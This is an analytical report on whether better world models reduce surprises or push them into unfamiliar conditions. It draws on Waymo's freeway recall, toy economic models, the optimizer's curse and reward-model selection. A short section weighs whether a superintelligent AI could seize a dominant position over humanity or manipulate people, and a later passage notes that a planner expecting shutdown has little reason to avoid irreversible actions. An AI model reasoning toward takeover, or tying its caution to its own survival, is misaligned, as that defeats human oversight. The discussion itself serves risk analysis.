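# Does greater intelligence reduce surprises, or move them into unfamiliar conditions?

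## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People, companies and AI systems choose actions by predicting their consequences, and all of them sometimes predict wrongly. Greater intelligence, in the sense that matters here, improves these predictions and could therefore reduce unpleasant surprises. It also makes new undertakings feasible, including some in conditions nobody has experienced, where predictions are least accurate. Which effect is larger, and when, matters in practice to engineers and regulators, and has become disputed in debates about the risks of advanced AI.

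Waymo's robotaxis show the problem on a small scale. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to paying passengers in November 2025, after millions of freeway miles with employees and guests on board, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" in eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that some of the cars drove into freeway construction zones the next spring,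 which led to a recall, and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after more such incidents.

### The basic terms

A *world model* is whatever a planner uses to predict the results of its actions. It may be a set of equations, as in weather forecasting, a neural network, or an experienced person's judgement. *Model error* is the difference between what the world model predicts and what happens. If the forecast for a night is 1°C and the temperature turns out to be −1°C, the error is two degrees. A *surprise* is a model error large enough to upset the plan that relied on the prediction. An error of two degrees makes no difference to someone choosing a coat, but it is a surprise to a road crew that left its salt in the depot because no frost was forecast. Whether an error becomes a surprise therefore depends on the plan as well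 as the model, and a plan with more slack can tolerate larger errors.

A surprise does not always cause harm. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than a small fire should have made it. The lieutenant could not say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor then collapsed. The fire was in a basement he did not know existed. His world model and his plan had both failed, but he noticed in time to get his crew out.

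A *regime* is a set of conditions under which the same regularities hold, such as dry city streets or calm markets. Ice puts a driver in a different regime because stopping distance no longer has its usual relation to speed. *Novelty* is how far an action lies from the conditions the planner has data on. For a taxi fleet with data on Phoenix, an unfamiliar side street there has a little novelty, and a freeway at night with half its lanes closed has much more. Waymo's freeway service was less novel than it may look, given the miles Waymo had already logged. The trouble came in one type of freeway driving, for which those miles presumably included few examples.

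*Extrapolation* is prediction outside the range of conditions that the model's data came from. Suppose an engineer has loaded a beam with up to ten tonnes and measured how far it sags. The engineer can fairly safely predict the sag at seven tonnes, but predicting it at fifteen is extrapolation, and could be wrong because the beam may crack at twelve. Heninger and Johnson (2023) state the general rule in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that we should trust a theory only in the regimes where somebody has tested it.

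*Calibration* is the match between a planner's stated confidence and how often it is right. If rain falls on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance, her forecasts at that level are well calibrated. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a forecaster who announces the long-run average every morning will be well calibrated but nearly useless. Calibration helps a planner know when to hold back. But it is established only for the conditions in which it was checked, so confidence that is about right in the city may be far too high on a freeway.

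It also matters whose surprise is meant. A strong chess program may give up its queen after calculating the consequences to the end, which surprises the spectators but not the program. A plan can also fail without the planner detecting anything unusual. In May 2026 a Waymo carried Elliot Slade and his fiancée through a construction zone with police in pursuit, and Slade told CBS News that he thought they were going to die. If the software failed to recognise the zone, nothing in its own predictions marked the trip as unusual. The error still counts as a surprise, because the plan assumed the road was open and it was closed. The planner in such a case may be the software, which picks the lane, or the company, which picks the roads, and by the end of that month events had upset the plans of both.

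"Surprises" here means the planner's own surprises, including any it doesn't notice at the time. Onlookers' surprise instead reflects how poorly they understand the planner, and it can grow as the planner gets better.

### Two answers

The *reduction view* holds that better models reduce surprises overall. One argument for it comes from the definition of intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which Sotala interprets as an ability to learn from few observations which actions will bring the most reward. On this definition, having fewer surprises is close to being part of what intelligence means, and the "wide range" includes environments the agent has never met. A better model can also cover two regimes that would otherwise have to be learned separately. For example, a driver who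 understands friction does not have to learn to drive on ice and gravel from scratch. A more capable planner should also be better at spotting the gaps in its own knowledge, and it can then run tests to fill them or avoid situations where they matter.

The *relocation view* is that better planners attempt more, so surprises reappear where there is no data. A sensible planner takes harder actions until the likely failures outweigh the gains. Improving its model moves that point outward, so actions that were once reckless become reasonable, and the planner takes them and is again working near the limit of what it can predict. Waymo's announcement fits this pattern, since Waymo gave its performance on real roads as a reason for expanding. The argument doesn't require overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated planner might knowingly accept more surprises because the rewards are worth it, although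 a poorly calibrated one will accept more than it intended.

Supporters of both views can agree that a better model leads to fewer surprises on a task that stays the same. They disagree about how much more ambitious a planner becomes when its model improves, and how much of the improvement carries over to the new conditions. These are empirical questions, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for taxis, banks and AI agents.

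### Four quantities

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Sort a planner's actions into kinds, such as city trips and freeway trips. For each kind *k*, let *n* be the number of actions, *p* the chance that one of them ends in a surprise, and *h* the average harm when it does. Four quantities then need separate names:

- The *fixed-kind rate* is surprises per action of a fixed kind, or *p* for that kind.
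- The *actual rate* is surprises per action actually taken, whatever the mix: the sum of *n* × *p* over all kinds, divided by the sum of *n*.
- *Total surprises* are the sum of *n* × *p*.
- *Total harm* is the sum of *n* × *p* × *h*.

A better model directly affects *p*. The planner's choices determine *n*, and *h* depends mostly on where the surprise happens. Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, pointed out in International Business Times UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* that errors can have more serious consequences on freeways because speeds are higher.

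In an invented example, a self-driving fleet makes 100,000 city trips a year with its old model and avoids the freeway, where it would do badly. A new model cuts the surprise rate by 60% on both kinds of road, and the operator adds 50,000 freeway trips. A city surprise does one unit of harm and a freeway surprise does five.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| City trips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
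| Freeway trips | 0 | 50,000 |
| Surprises per 10,000 city trips | 10 | 4 |
| Surprises per 10,000 freeway trips | 50 (had it tried) | 20 |
| Surprises per 10,000 trips actually taken | 10 | 9.3 |
| Total surprises | 100 | 140 |
| Total harm | 100 | 540 |

The new model's fixed-kind rate is lower on both city streets and freeways, and even its actual rate is slightly lower, yet total harm rises more than fivefold. This result depends on the number of freeway trips. With 20,000 instead of 50,000, total surprises would drop to 80, but total harm would still rise to 240. With fewer than 6,000, all four quantities would fall. An engineer could therefore correctly report an improvement while an insurer correctly reports a deterioration.

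Something similar has happened in Los Angeles, without the difference in severity. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars there tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. If both are true over the same period, the mileage must have more than tripled. Waymo warns against reading crash counts without mileage, and the company is right if the question is how well the cars drive, but a hospital deciding how many ambulances to run would want the count.

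Total harm as defined here also doesn't subtract the harm from whatever the new actions replaced. Waymo reports 0.86 injury-causing crashes per million miles for its own cars in Los Angeles, compared with a human benchmark of 2.49. If robotaxi miles replace human-driven miles, injuries in the city should fall even as the fleet's own total rises, but miles that nobody would otherwise have driven add to the injuries. The jump in harm in the table has not appeared on real freeways so far. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo still lost its freeway service because of the surprises, which is a different kind of harm.

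### Where errors come from

Model errors have at least four sources, and intelligence does not help equally with all of them.

Some errors come from *missing data*. The model has the right form but lacks observations, as when a fleet new to a city has no data on which underpass floods. More driving fixes these errors. A cleverer planner can learn more from the same observations, but it still needs some.

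Others come from *wrong structure*, where the model leaves out something that matters. A formula on which a beam's sag is always proportional to its load has no term for cracking, and a thousand more tests below ten tonnes will not add one. They will only make the engineer more confident in the formula. Intelligence probably helps most with this kind of error, since finding a better form for a model largely takes thought. Sotala lists computing time as a limit on long-range prediction, along with uncertainty about the data and the model. Too little computing time often leads to wrong structure, because the planner has to use a simpler model.

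Even after a failure, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was missing data or wrong structure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo attributed the construction-zone incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. We would expect thin data to cause recognition failures. Ranking hazards wrongly is closer to a structural fault, and more footage of construction zones might do little to fix it.

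*Irreducible error* is error that no model can remove. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially, and Heninger and Johnson note that some of them are too small for any possible instrument to measure. A planner can only reduce how much depends on the prediction.

The last source is *reaction*, in which other people respond to the planner and change what it was trying to predict. A navigation app that sends every driver down the same empty street will fill the street. A company planning to expand has to predict the actions of a regulator that is also watching the company. An opponent may do whatever the planner is least ready for. A better model of the world can then be worth less than it seems, because its value depends on how it compares with the other side's models.

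In a list that Sotala reproduces from the psychologist James Shanteau (1992), weather forecasters, test pilots, soil judges and chess masters perform well as experts, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stock brokers perform badly. Shanteau's explanation involved feedback. A forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. Almost everyone in the second group also has to predict people. Chess masters do too, but within fixed rules and with the whole board in view. The list covers only humans, so it is weak evidence about what a machine could manage, but it suggests that experience alone will not produce a good world model in every field.

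### The question in arguments about AI risk

The same question divides people who write about *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some hold that even a superintelligent adversary would make mistakes because of contingencies in the physical and social world. As Sotala summarises the argument, made by Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) among others, the environment is so unpredictable that beyond some point each further gain in foresight requires exponentially more resources. Heninger and Johnson add that if chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, as they think likely, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people.

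Others believe that greater intelligence removes most of the surprises that matter. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have both described scenarios in which an AI quickly gains a dominant position over humanity. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are anywhere near them. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that, because limits exist, AI couldn't predict much better than humans do. But it doesn't show that an AI's plans would work, because an AI that predicts far better than any human may also need to predict far more, particularly if seizing power would require doing things that have never been done before.

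Limits on prediction mean that both sides of such a contest can be surprised. An AI's plan may fail because of something the AI did not foresee, and the human defence may fail because the AI foresaw something the defenders did not.

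## When a better model leads to more surprises and when to fewer

When a planner's world model improves, how much bolder it becomes depends on what it stands to gain by being bolder. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) mentions both effects: an AI agent with a better world model is more capable in general, but may also be less likely to cause unintended consequences. The small mathematical model below can show when each effect is stronger. It is an illustration invented for this report and is not based on data, though economists have published several models of similar trade-offs.

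### Choosing how far to go

A planner with capability *c* (the quality of its world model) chooses an action with novelty *d*. The action brings a benefit *B*(*d*) and an expected loss from surprises of *k*·*d*ᵖ/*c*. The constant *k* reflects how error-prone the field is, and the exponent *p* reflects how steeply losses grow with distance from the data. (*k* and *p* had different meanings in the four quantities above.) Expected loss combines the chance of a surprise with the harm it does, so it corresponds to total harm in the robotaxi example. Doubling *c* halves the expected loss from any action.

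The planner wants the largest net gain, *B*(*d*) − *k*·*d*ᵖ/*c*. It keeps adding novelty until the next bit would add as much loss as benefit:

*B*′(*d*) = *p*·*k*·*d*ᵖ⁻¹/*c*

Here *B*′(*d*) is the rate at which the benefit rises with novelty. Multiplying both sides by *d*/*p* turns the right-hand side into the expected loss itself:

expected loss at the best *d* = *d*·*B*′(*d*)/*p*

Capability now affects the expected loss only through *d*, and a more capable planner chooses a larger *d*. Its expected loss therefore rises or falls with *d*·*B*′(*d*), which measures the benefit of a given percentage increase in novelty. If each doubling of novelty adds more benefit than the last, benefits grow faster than the logarithm of *d*, and a better world model raises the expected loss. If every doubling adds the same benefit, benefits are logarithmic and the expected loss does not change. If each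 doubling adds less than the last, the expected loss falls.

In the table, *k* = 1 and *p* = 2. When *c* = 1, all four planners have novelty 1, benefit 2, expected loss 1 and net gain 1. The table shows their values when *c* rises to 4.

| Benefit formula | Chosen novelty | Benefit | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fixed at *d* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 − 2/*d* | 1.59 | 2.74 | 0.63 | 2.11 |
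| 2 + 2 ln *d* | 2 | 3.39 | 1 | 2.39 |
| 2*d* | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

With *B* = 2*d*, the best *d* equals *c*, so novelty, expected loss and net gain all rise from 1 to 4. With the target fixed, the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.25. Surprises therefore tend to decrease when the goal is fixed and increase when ambition is open-ended. A robotaxi company that only wanted to serve its present streets would be close to the top row, and one that wanted to serve every road in the country would be closer to the bottom.

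The planner is better off in every row. It could always repeat its old action at a quarter of the old loss, so it will choose a bolder action only if that is better still. Even in the bottom row, the expected loss is still half the benefit, as it was before.

### Published models of the same choice

The formula 4 − 2/*d* resembles the choice of speed on a trip of fixed length. A 60-kilometre trip takes an hour at 60 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 30 minutes, but doubling it again saves only 15. So if a road becomes safer, drivers should speed up somewhat, but not enough to cancel the improvement. *Considerations on speed selection and risk homeostasis in driving* reaches a similar conclusion from a general model of speed choice. It finds that drivers can use up the whole safety gain, which is called "risk homeostasis", only under very restrictive conditions, but can partly compensate under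 more general ones. The logarithmic row corresponds to homeostasis, and real benefits would follow that exact curve only by coincidence. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, also makes the size of the offset depend on a single parameter for diminishing returns, and derives the conditions under which people more than cancel a safety measure.

Economists have also modelled how researchers choose the novelty of their questions. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, picture research questions as points on a line, where neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Each discovery improves society's guesses about the questions between it and what was already known. A more distant discovery covers more of these questions, but the guesses about each are less precise. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, gives the benefit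 of a discovery at distance *d* beyond the frontier as *d* − *d*²/(6*q*), where *q* is how much imprecision users of the knowledge will tolerate. This benefit peaks at *d* = 3*q*, and researchers never choose to go further.

The relocation view fails in this setting. As research gets cheaper, researchers move out towards 3*q*, but they also choose a higher chance of success, so they fail less often. The invented model leads to the same conclusion, because researchers choose distances above 2*q* and *d*·*B*′(*d*) is already falling beyond 1.5*q*. The result depends on a ceiling on the value of novelty. That assumption is reasonable for a scientist whose discovery has to connect with existing knowledge, but less so for a company entering new markets. Failure here also means only that the researcher doesn't find the answer, which is milder than most surprises.

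### When the planner misjudges its own error

This assumes that the planner knows how wrong it is likely to be. Suppose instead that *B* = 2*d* and the true *k* is 1, but the planner believes it is 0.5. It then chooses *d* = 2*c*, twice the best value. It expects a benefit of 4*c* and a loss of 2*c*, for a net gain twice that of a well-calibrated planner. The true loss is 4*c*, so its net gain is zero.

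This happens at every level of capability. A planner with *c* = 4 that makes this mistake gains nothing, while a well-calibrated planner with *c* = 1 gains 1. Calibration therefore matters separately from accuracy, and a more capable planner loses more from the mistake because it had more to gain. The opposite mistake does much less harm, since a planner that believes *k* is 2 chooses *d* = *c*/2 and still keeps three quarters of the available gain. With a fixed target, neither mistake changes the outcome unless it affects whether the planner makes the attempt.

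Gamblers know a version of this result. The Kelly criterion gives the share of wealth to stake on a repeated favourable bet for the fastest long-run growth. For an even-money bet, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Ziemba and MacLean describe a blackjack card counter who wins 51% of the time and should therefore stake 2%. Staking half the Kelly amount keeps about three quarters of the growth, while staking twice the Kelly amount gives no growth beyond the risk-free rate. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in the invented model, since for small stakes the growth rate is roughly the edge times the stake, minus half the square of the stake. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a forum post, concludes that bettors who are unsure of their edge should stake less than the formula recommends, because overconfidence costs them more than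 underconfidence.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, separates accuracy from calibration in another way, by comparing an AI's knowledge to a bridge. The bridge's pylons are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart, and the long spans sag dangerously. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the distance is still on the longer ones. A user who can see the pylons can keep to the short spans.

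Gans finds that once a system is reliable enough to use blindly, better calibration helps less. In the invented model with *B* = 2*d*, it helps more as capability grows. The results differ because Gans's user faces the same range of tasks throughout, while the planner in the invented model moves on to harder ones. A planner may also underestimate its error without being overconfident in general, since choosing the best-looking of many plans favours plans whose flaws it has missed.

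### When others bear the loss

A planner that bears only half of the loss makes the same choice as one that underestimates the loss by half. It chooses *d* = 2*c* and gains 2*c*, while other people lose 2*c*. We can therefore infer little about everyone else from the finding that the planner is always better off.

Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, work through a similar problem, building on the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that drivers respond to safety devices by taking less care. In their numerical examples, a new technology cuts the harm from an accident or illness from 10 to 9, and people choose how careful to be:

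- If only a person's own care affects the risk, the chance of a loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the expected loss from 2 to 2.7. People are still better off, because they save so much effort that their total cost falls from 7 to 6.75.
- If the risk depends mostly on how careful others are, everyone's total cost rises from 1.45 to 1.535. Each person gains by relaxing but loses more because everyone else has relaxed too.

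The type of improvement also matters. *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) presents a model in which rules that reduce the loss per accident increase the harm to others, while rules that reduce the number of accidents decrease it. Hoy and Polborn are less definite about technologies that make accidents rarer, since better brakes may make it more worthwhile to pay attention, but rumble strips may make drivers less inclined to stop for a rest. A better world model mainly makes surprises rarer, so these analyses suggest it is less likely than an airbag to encourage carelessness. But both analyses deal with how carefully people do an activity, and a planner with a better world model may choose a different activity.

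### Losses the planner cannot recover from

In the basic model, the planner can absorb every loss. Suppose that an action of novelty *d* also carries a 0.1·*d*²/*c* chance of ruin, and that ruin would wipe out all the planner's future gains, worth, say, 10*c*, since a more capable planner has a better future to lose. With *B* = 2*d*, the best novelty is now *c*/(1 + *c*) instead of *c*, so it stays below 1 however capable the planner becomes. As *c* goes from 1 to 4, chosen novelty rises only from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of ruin falls from 2.5% to 1.6%.

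*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* also suggests that AI systems planning over longer periods could pursue harder goals but might act more prudently and avoid irreversible actions. But this restraint comes entirely from the value of the future to the planner, so one that expects to be shut down tomorrow, or to lose everything anyway, has little reason to hold back.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same kind of reasoning to society. He asks how long people should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Jones says that his risk figures are made up. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption is worth the same, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a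 risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which puts an upper limit on how good life can get, society should stop after 4.5 years, accepting a 4% risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, society should not use it at all in either case.

Putting lower risks into Jones's formula shows what happens as the technology gets safer:

| Extinction risk per year of use | Total risk accepted, logarithmic utility | Total risk accepted, coefficient of 2 |
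|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3% |

With logarithmic utility, safer AI leads to a higher chance of extinction because people use it for much longer. Consumption grows at a steady rate, so every extra year adds the same amount of utility, as every extra unit of novelty does when *B* = 2*d*. With a coefficient of 2, the benefits level off and the total risk eventually falls again. It would be unwise to rely on these percentages, but they show that a planner that values further gains highly enough may not be cautious even when extinction is possible.

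### Boundaries, learning and opponents

In the invented model, errors grow smoothly with novelty. Real errors may jump when an action crosses into another regime, and in that case a better model can make a planner less bold. Gans (2025) considers scientists whose discoveries will be used together with an AI that fills gaps between known results. Given a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, such an AI can predict the effect at 30 but not at 100. He assumes the AI is perfectly reliable across gaps up to a certain width and useless across wider ones.

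When *q* = 1 and research costs almost nothing, a scientist without AI goes 3 units beyond the frontier for a benefit of 1.5. An AI that can bridge 1 unit makes a discovery at that distance worth only 1, so the scientist still goes 3 units. If the AI can bridge 2 units, a discovery at distance 2 is worth 2, so the scientist goes only that far. The scientist goes further than before only when the AI can bridge more than 3 units.

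Stopping exactly at the boundary is risky if the planner has misjudged where it is. If the AI can bridge only 1.9 units instead of 2, the benefit drops by a third, from 2 to 1.33. A similar overshoot in the smooth model reduces the net gain by about 0.3%.

Some evidence suggests that better tools can narrow what scientists work on. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers. The study found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%. This is consistent with scientists retreating to topics where AI works well. But more scientists could also be crowding into the same fields, where each may still be taking large steps.

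The invented model also covers only a single choice, so it ignores learning. A planner that survives a surprise has new data, and the same action is less novel the next time. This gives the planner a reason to go further than is optimal in the model. Carnehl and Schneider find that research far from existing knowledge brings too little immediate benefit to justify it on that basis alone, but can still be worth funding because it guides later researchers. Learning strengthens the case for accepting small surprises early, but not ruinous ones, because no one would be left to use what was learned.

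If opponents raise *k* as fast as *c* grows, the better world model brings no gain. A race can also make boldness more valuable, because a small lead may decide who wins. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum private risk was set at its highest level, 0.9. Cheaper inputs do not necessarily improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers and finds that the effect depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with computing power.

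## Why the plan that looks best tends to disappoint

In the invented model, a planner that underestimated its losses by half ended up with no gain. Picking the plan that looks best out of many can lead to the same kind of mistake, even if the planner's predictions are right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a planner makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options, meaning that the error on each option averages zero. It then picks the option with the highest estimate. An option is more likely to win if its error is positive, so the errors of winning options average more than zero. The planner should therefore expect to get less than the winning estimate, even though each estimate was unbiased.

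In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. A planner who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average but gets zero, so the *expected disappointment* is 0.85.

No option was better than the one this planner chose. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* explains that the problem is the optimistic estimate, not the decision. The estimate does harm when something else depends on it, as when a company borrows against the profit it expects. A reader of the post compares the problem to contract bidding, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job.

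### How disappointment grows with search

For *n* equally good options whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the expected disappointment is σ times the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. This is roughly σ√(2 ln *n*) for large *n*, but the formula overestimates it when *n* is small.

| Plans compared | Disappointment, σ = 1 | Disappointment, σ = 0.5 | √(2 ln *n*) |
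|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.02 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 5.26 |

Suppose one planner has σ = 1 and compares ten plans, while a better planner has σ = 0.5 and compares a million. Expected disappointment is about 1.54 for the first planner and about 2.43 for the better one, even though the better planner estimates each plan more accurately.

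But this result takes a lot of extra search. Going from ten plans to a million multiplies disappointment by only 3.2. With σ = 0.5, the better planner's disappointment would be smaller than the old one's as long as it searched fewer than about 570 plans. If it cut σ to 0.3, its disappointment would be smaller even if it searched the full million.

### When some plans really are better

Equally good options are the worst case for a planner, because its search has nothing to find. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were some distance apart. They had to correct the results later, after a consultant noticed an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, give these figures, again with σ = 1:

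| Gap between true values | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment still falls as the gap widens, but much more slowly than the original paper suggested. At a gap of 1, the planner usually picks the right option but overestimates it by half a standard deviation.

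The comparison between ten plans and a million also looks different if plans vary in quality. Let their true values be normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and on average a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winning estimate is error. With τ = 1:

| | Ten plans, σ = 1 | A million plans, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning estimate | 2.18 | 5.44 |
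| True value of the winner | 1.09 | 4.35 |
| Disappointment | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The disappointment is the same for both planners only by coincidence. The better planner gets a plan four times as good, and error makes up a fifth of its winning estimate instead of half. So the optimizer's curse doesn't show that better planners do worse. But their advantage depends on there being excellent plans to find. If no route crosses town in under eight minutes, then beyond some point a longer search mostly selects eight-minute routes that look faster than they are.

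Correlated errors usually reduce the curse. If a planner uses one forecast of fuel prices for all its plans, a mistake in the forecast moves every estimate together and hardly affects the choice. A correlation of ρ between each pair of errors multiplies disappointment by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The best-looking of a million plans will likewise disappoint by less than 2.43 if the plans are mostly variations on a few ideas. But the shared error remains, and it can upset whichever plan the planner chooses. A shared error does more harm when it affects only one family of plans. The engineer's formula that leaves out cracking overrates every design that puts more than twelve tonnes on the beam, so a thorough search will find those designs.

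### Errors with heavy tails

A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one. If the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*³, going from ten plans to a million multiplies the largest error by about 46, compared with 3.2 for a normal distribution.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the distribution of errors affects *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a second model, the *reward model*, picks the one it scores highest. They assume that true quality has an upper limit and that the reward model's errors are independent of it. If the errors are normally distributed, generating more answers keeps helping, because an extremely high score is more likely to come from a good answer with a moderate error than from a poor answer with an enormous one. If the errors are heavy-tailed,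 an enormous error is not much less likely than a large one, so an extreme score reveals almost nothing about quality. As *N* grows, the chosen answer eventually becomes no better than one picked at random.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can become worse than choosing at random if scoring errors are largest for the worst answers, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulated case of this kind, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.83. Average accuracy is a poor guide because the choice depends mostly on how accurate the highest scores are. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time.

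Real reward models have mostly done better than this. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model and found few such failures, all of them in code generation. These tests used only 32 answers per question, so they are weak evidence about larger searches. In a separate test on mathematics problems with up to 256 answers, accuracy showed no clear decline when the reward model was given the question. When it was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at four candidates and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the scores of two reward models were consistent with light tails, but they warn that this may not hold for future sources of reward.

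### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the planner would have expected before doing the analysis. With normal distributions, the revised estimate is

prior mean + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − prior mean)

Suppose that transport projects return £10 million on average, with a standard deviation of £3 million, and that analysts' errors have a standard deviation of £4 million. The highest estimate among many proposals is £25 million. The weight on the estimate is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, so the revised figure is 10 + 0.36 × 15 = £15.4 million. If the assumed distribution of returns and the error size are right, a planner that uses revised figures will not be disappointed on average, however many proposals it compared, because it chooses using only the estimates and the revised figures already take that information into account.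 The actual return will still typically differ from the revised figure by about £2.4 million, in either direction.

Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about the remedy, gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins with noisy labels. One box is labelled 50, and its label is off by at most one coin. The other nine labels can be off by as many as 19, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice.

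The correction can fail if the planner is wrong about the size of its own error. Suppose it moves to a country where its error has a standard deviation of £12 million, but it still assumes £4 million. The right weight on the estimate is now 0.06, and the project estimated at £25 million will return £10.9 million on average. The planner still expects £15.4 million. If the project costs £13 million, the planner will approve it and lose £2 million on average, even though it applied the correction properly. It could not have found the mistake in its record, because £4 million was the right figure everywhere it had worked before.

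In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how even careful analysts can overestimate the gains from a new policy. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, all but two of which estimated those gains with a predictive model. The usual defences were that the model was accurate and well calibrated on held-out data, that the historical decisions had been random, that the type of model was flexible enough, or that the policy had been chosen and evaluated on separate data. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which all of these hold and the reported gain is still spurious. Statistical methods that prevent overfitting pull a model's predictions towards zero where data are thin. This bias is small across the historical cases, but a new policy makes different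 decisions and can concentrate on the cases where the bias makes it look better than it is.

They then simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no policy could raise employment above the level from random assignment. Using the standard method, they still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are false, and one of the teams responded to the critique with new estimates that don't rely on a model. Such estimates use only cases where the historical decision matched the one the new policy would make, which works for refugee placement but not for an action that nobody has taken before.

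The best correction also depends on the planner's goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that estimating the value of a selected option calls for a different correction than minimising regret over the choice.

Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* disagree about whether a capable planner would make the correction for itself. One hopes that a superintelligence would have less of a problem with the curse than humans do. Another expects the problem to be as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it and a mind probably can't fully model itself. Others ask where the prior is supposed to come from.

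The optimist is right about familiar regimes, where a planner with a long record knows how large its errors tend to be and can easily calculate the correction. It can also look harder for faults in the leading plan before committing, as a further commenter recommends. It may even do fairly well in new regimes if it has entered many of them, since it can learn how much its errors usually grow when conditions change. But it would still be extrapolating from earlier changes of regime to the next one. The optimist's reply therefore shows how a planner can avoid the curse as a naive mistake, but the planner can still misjudge the size of its own errors, and it has the least evidence about them where its plans are most novel.

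### Controllers that exploit a learned model

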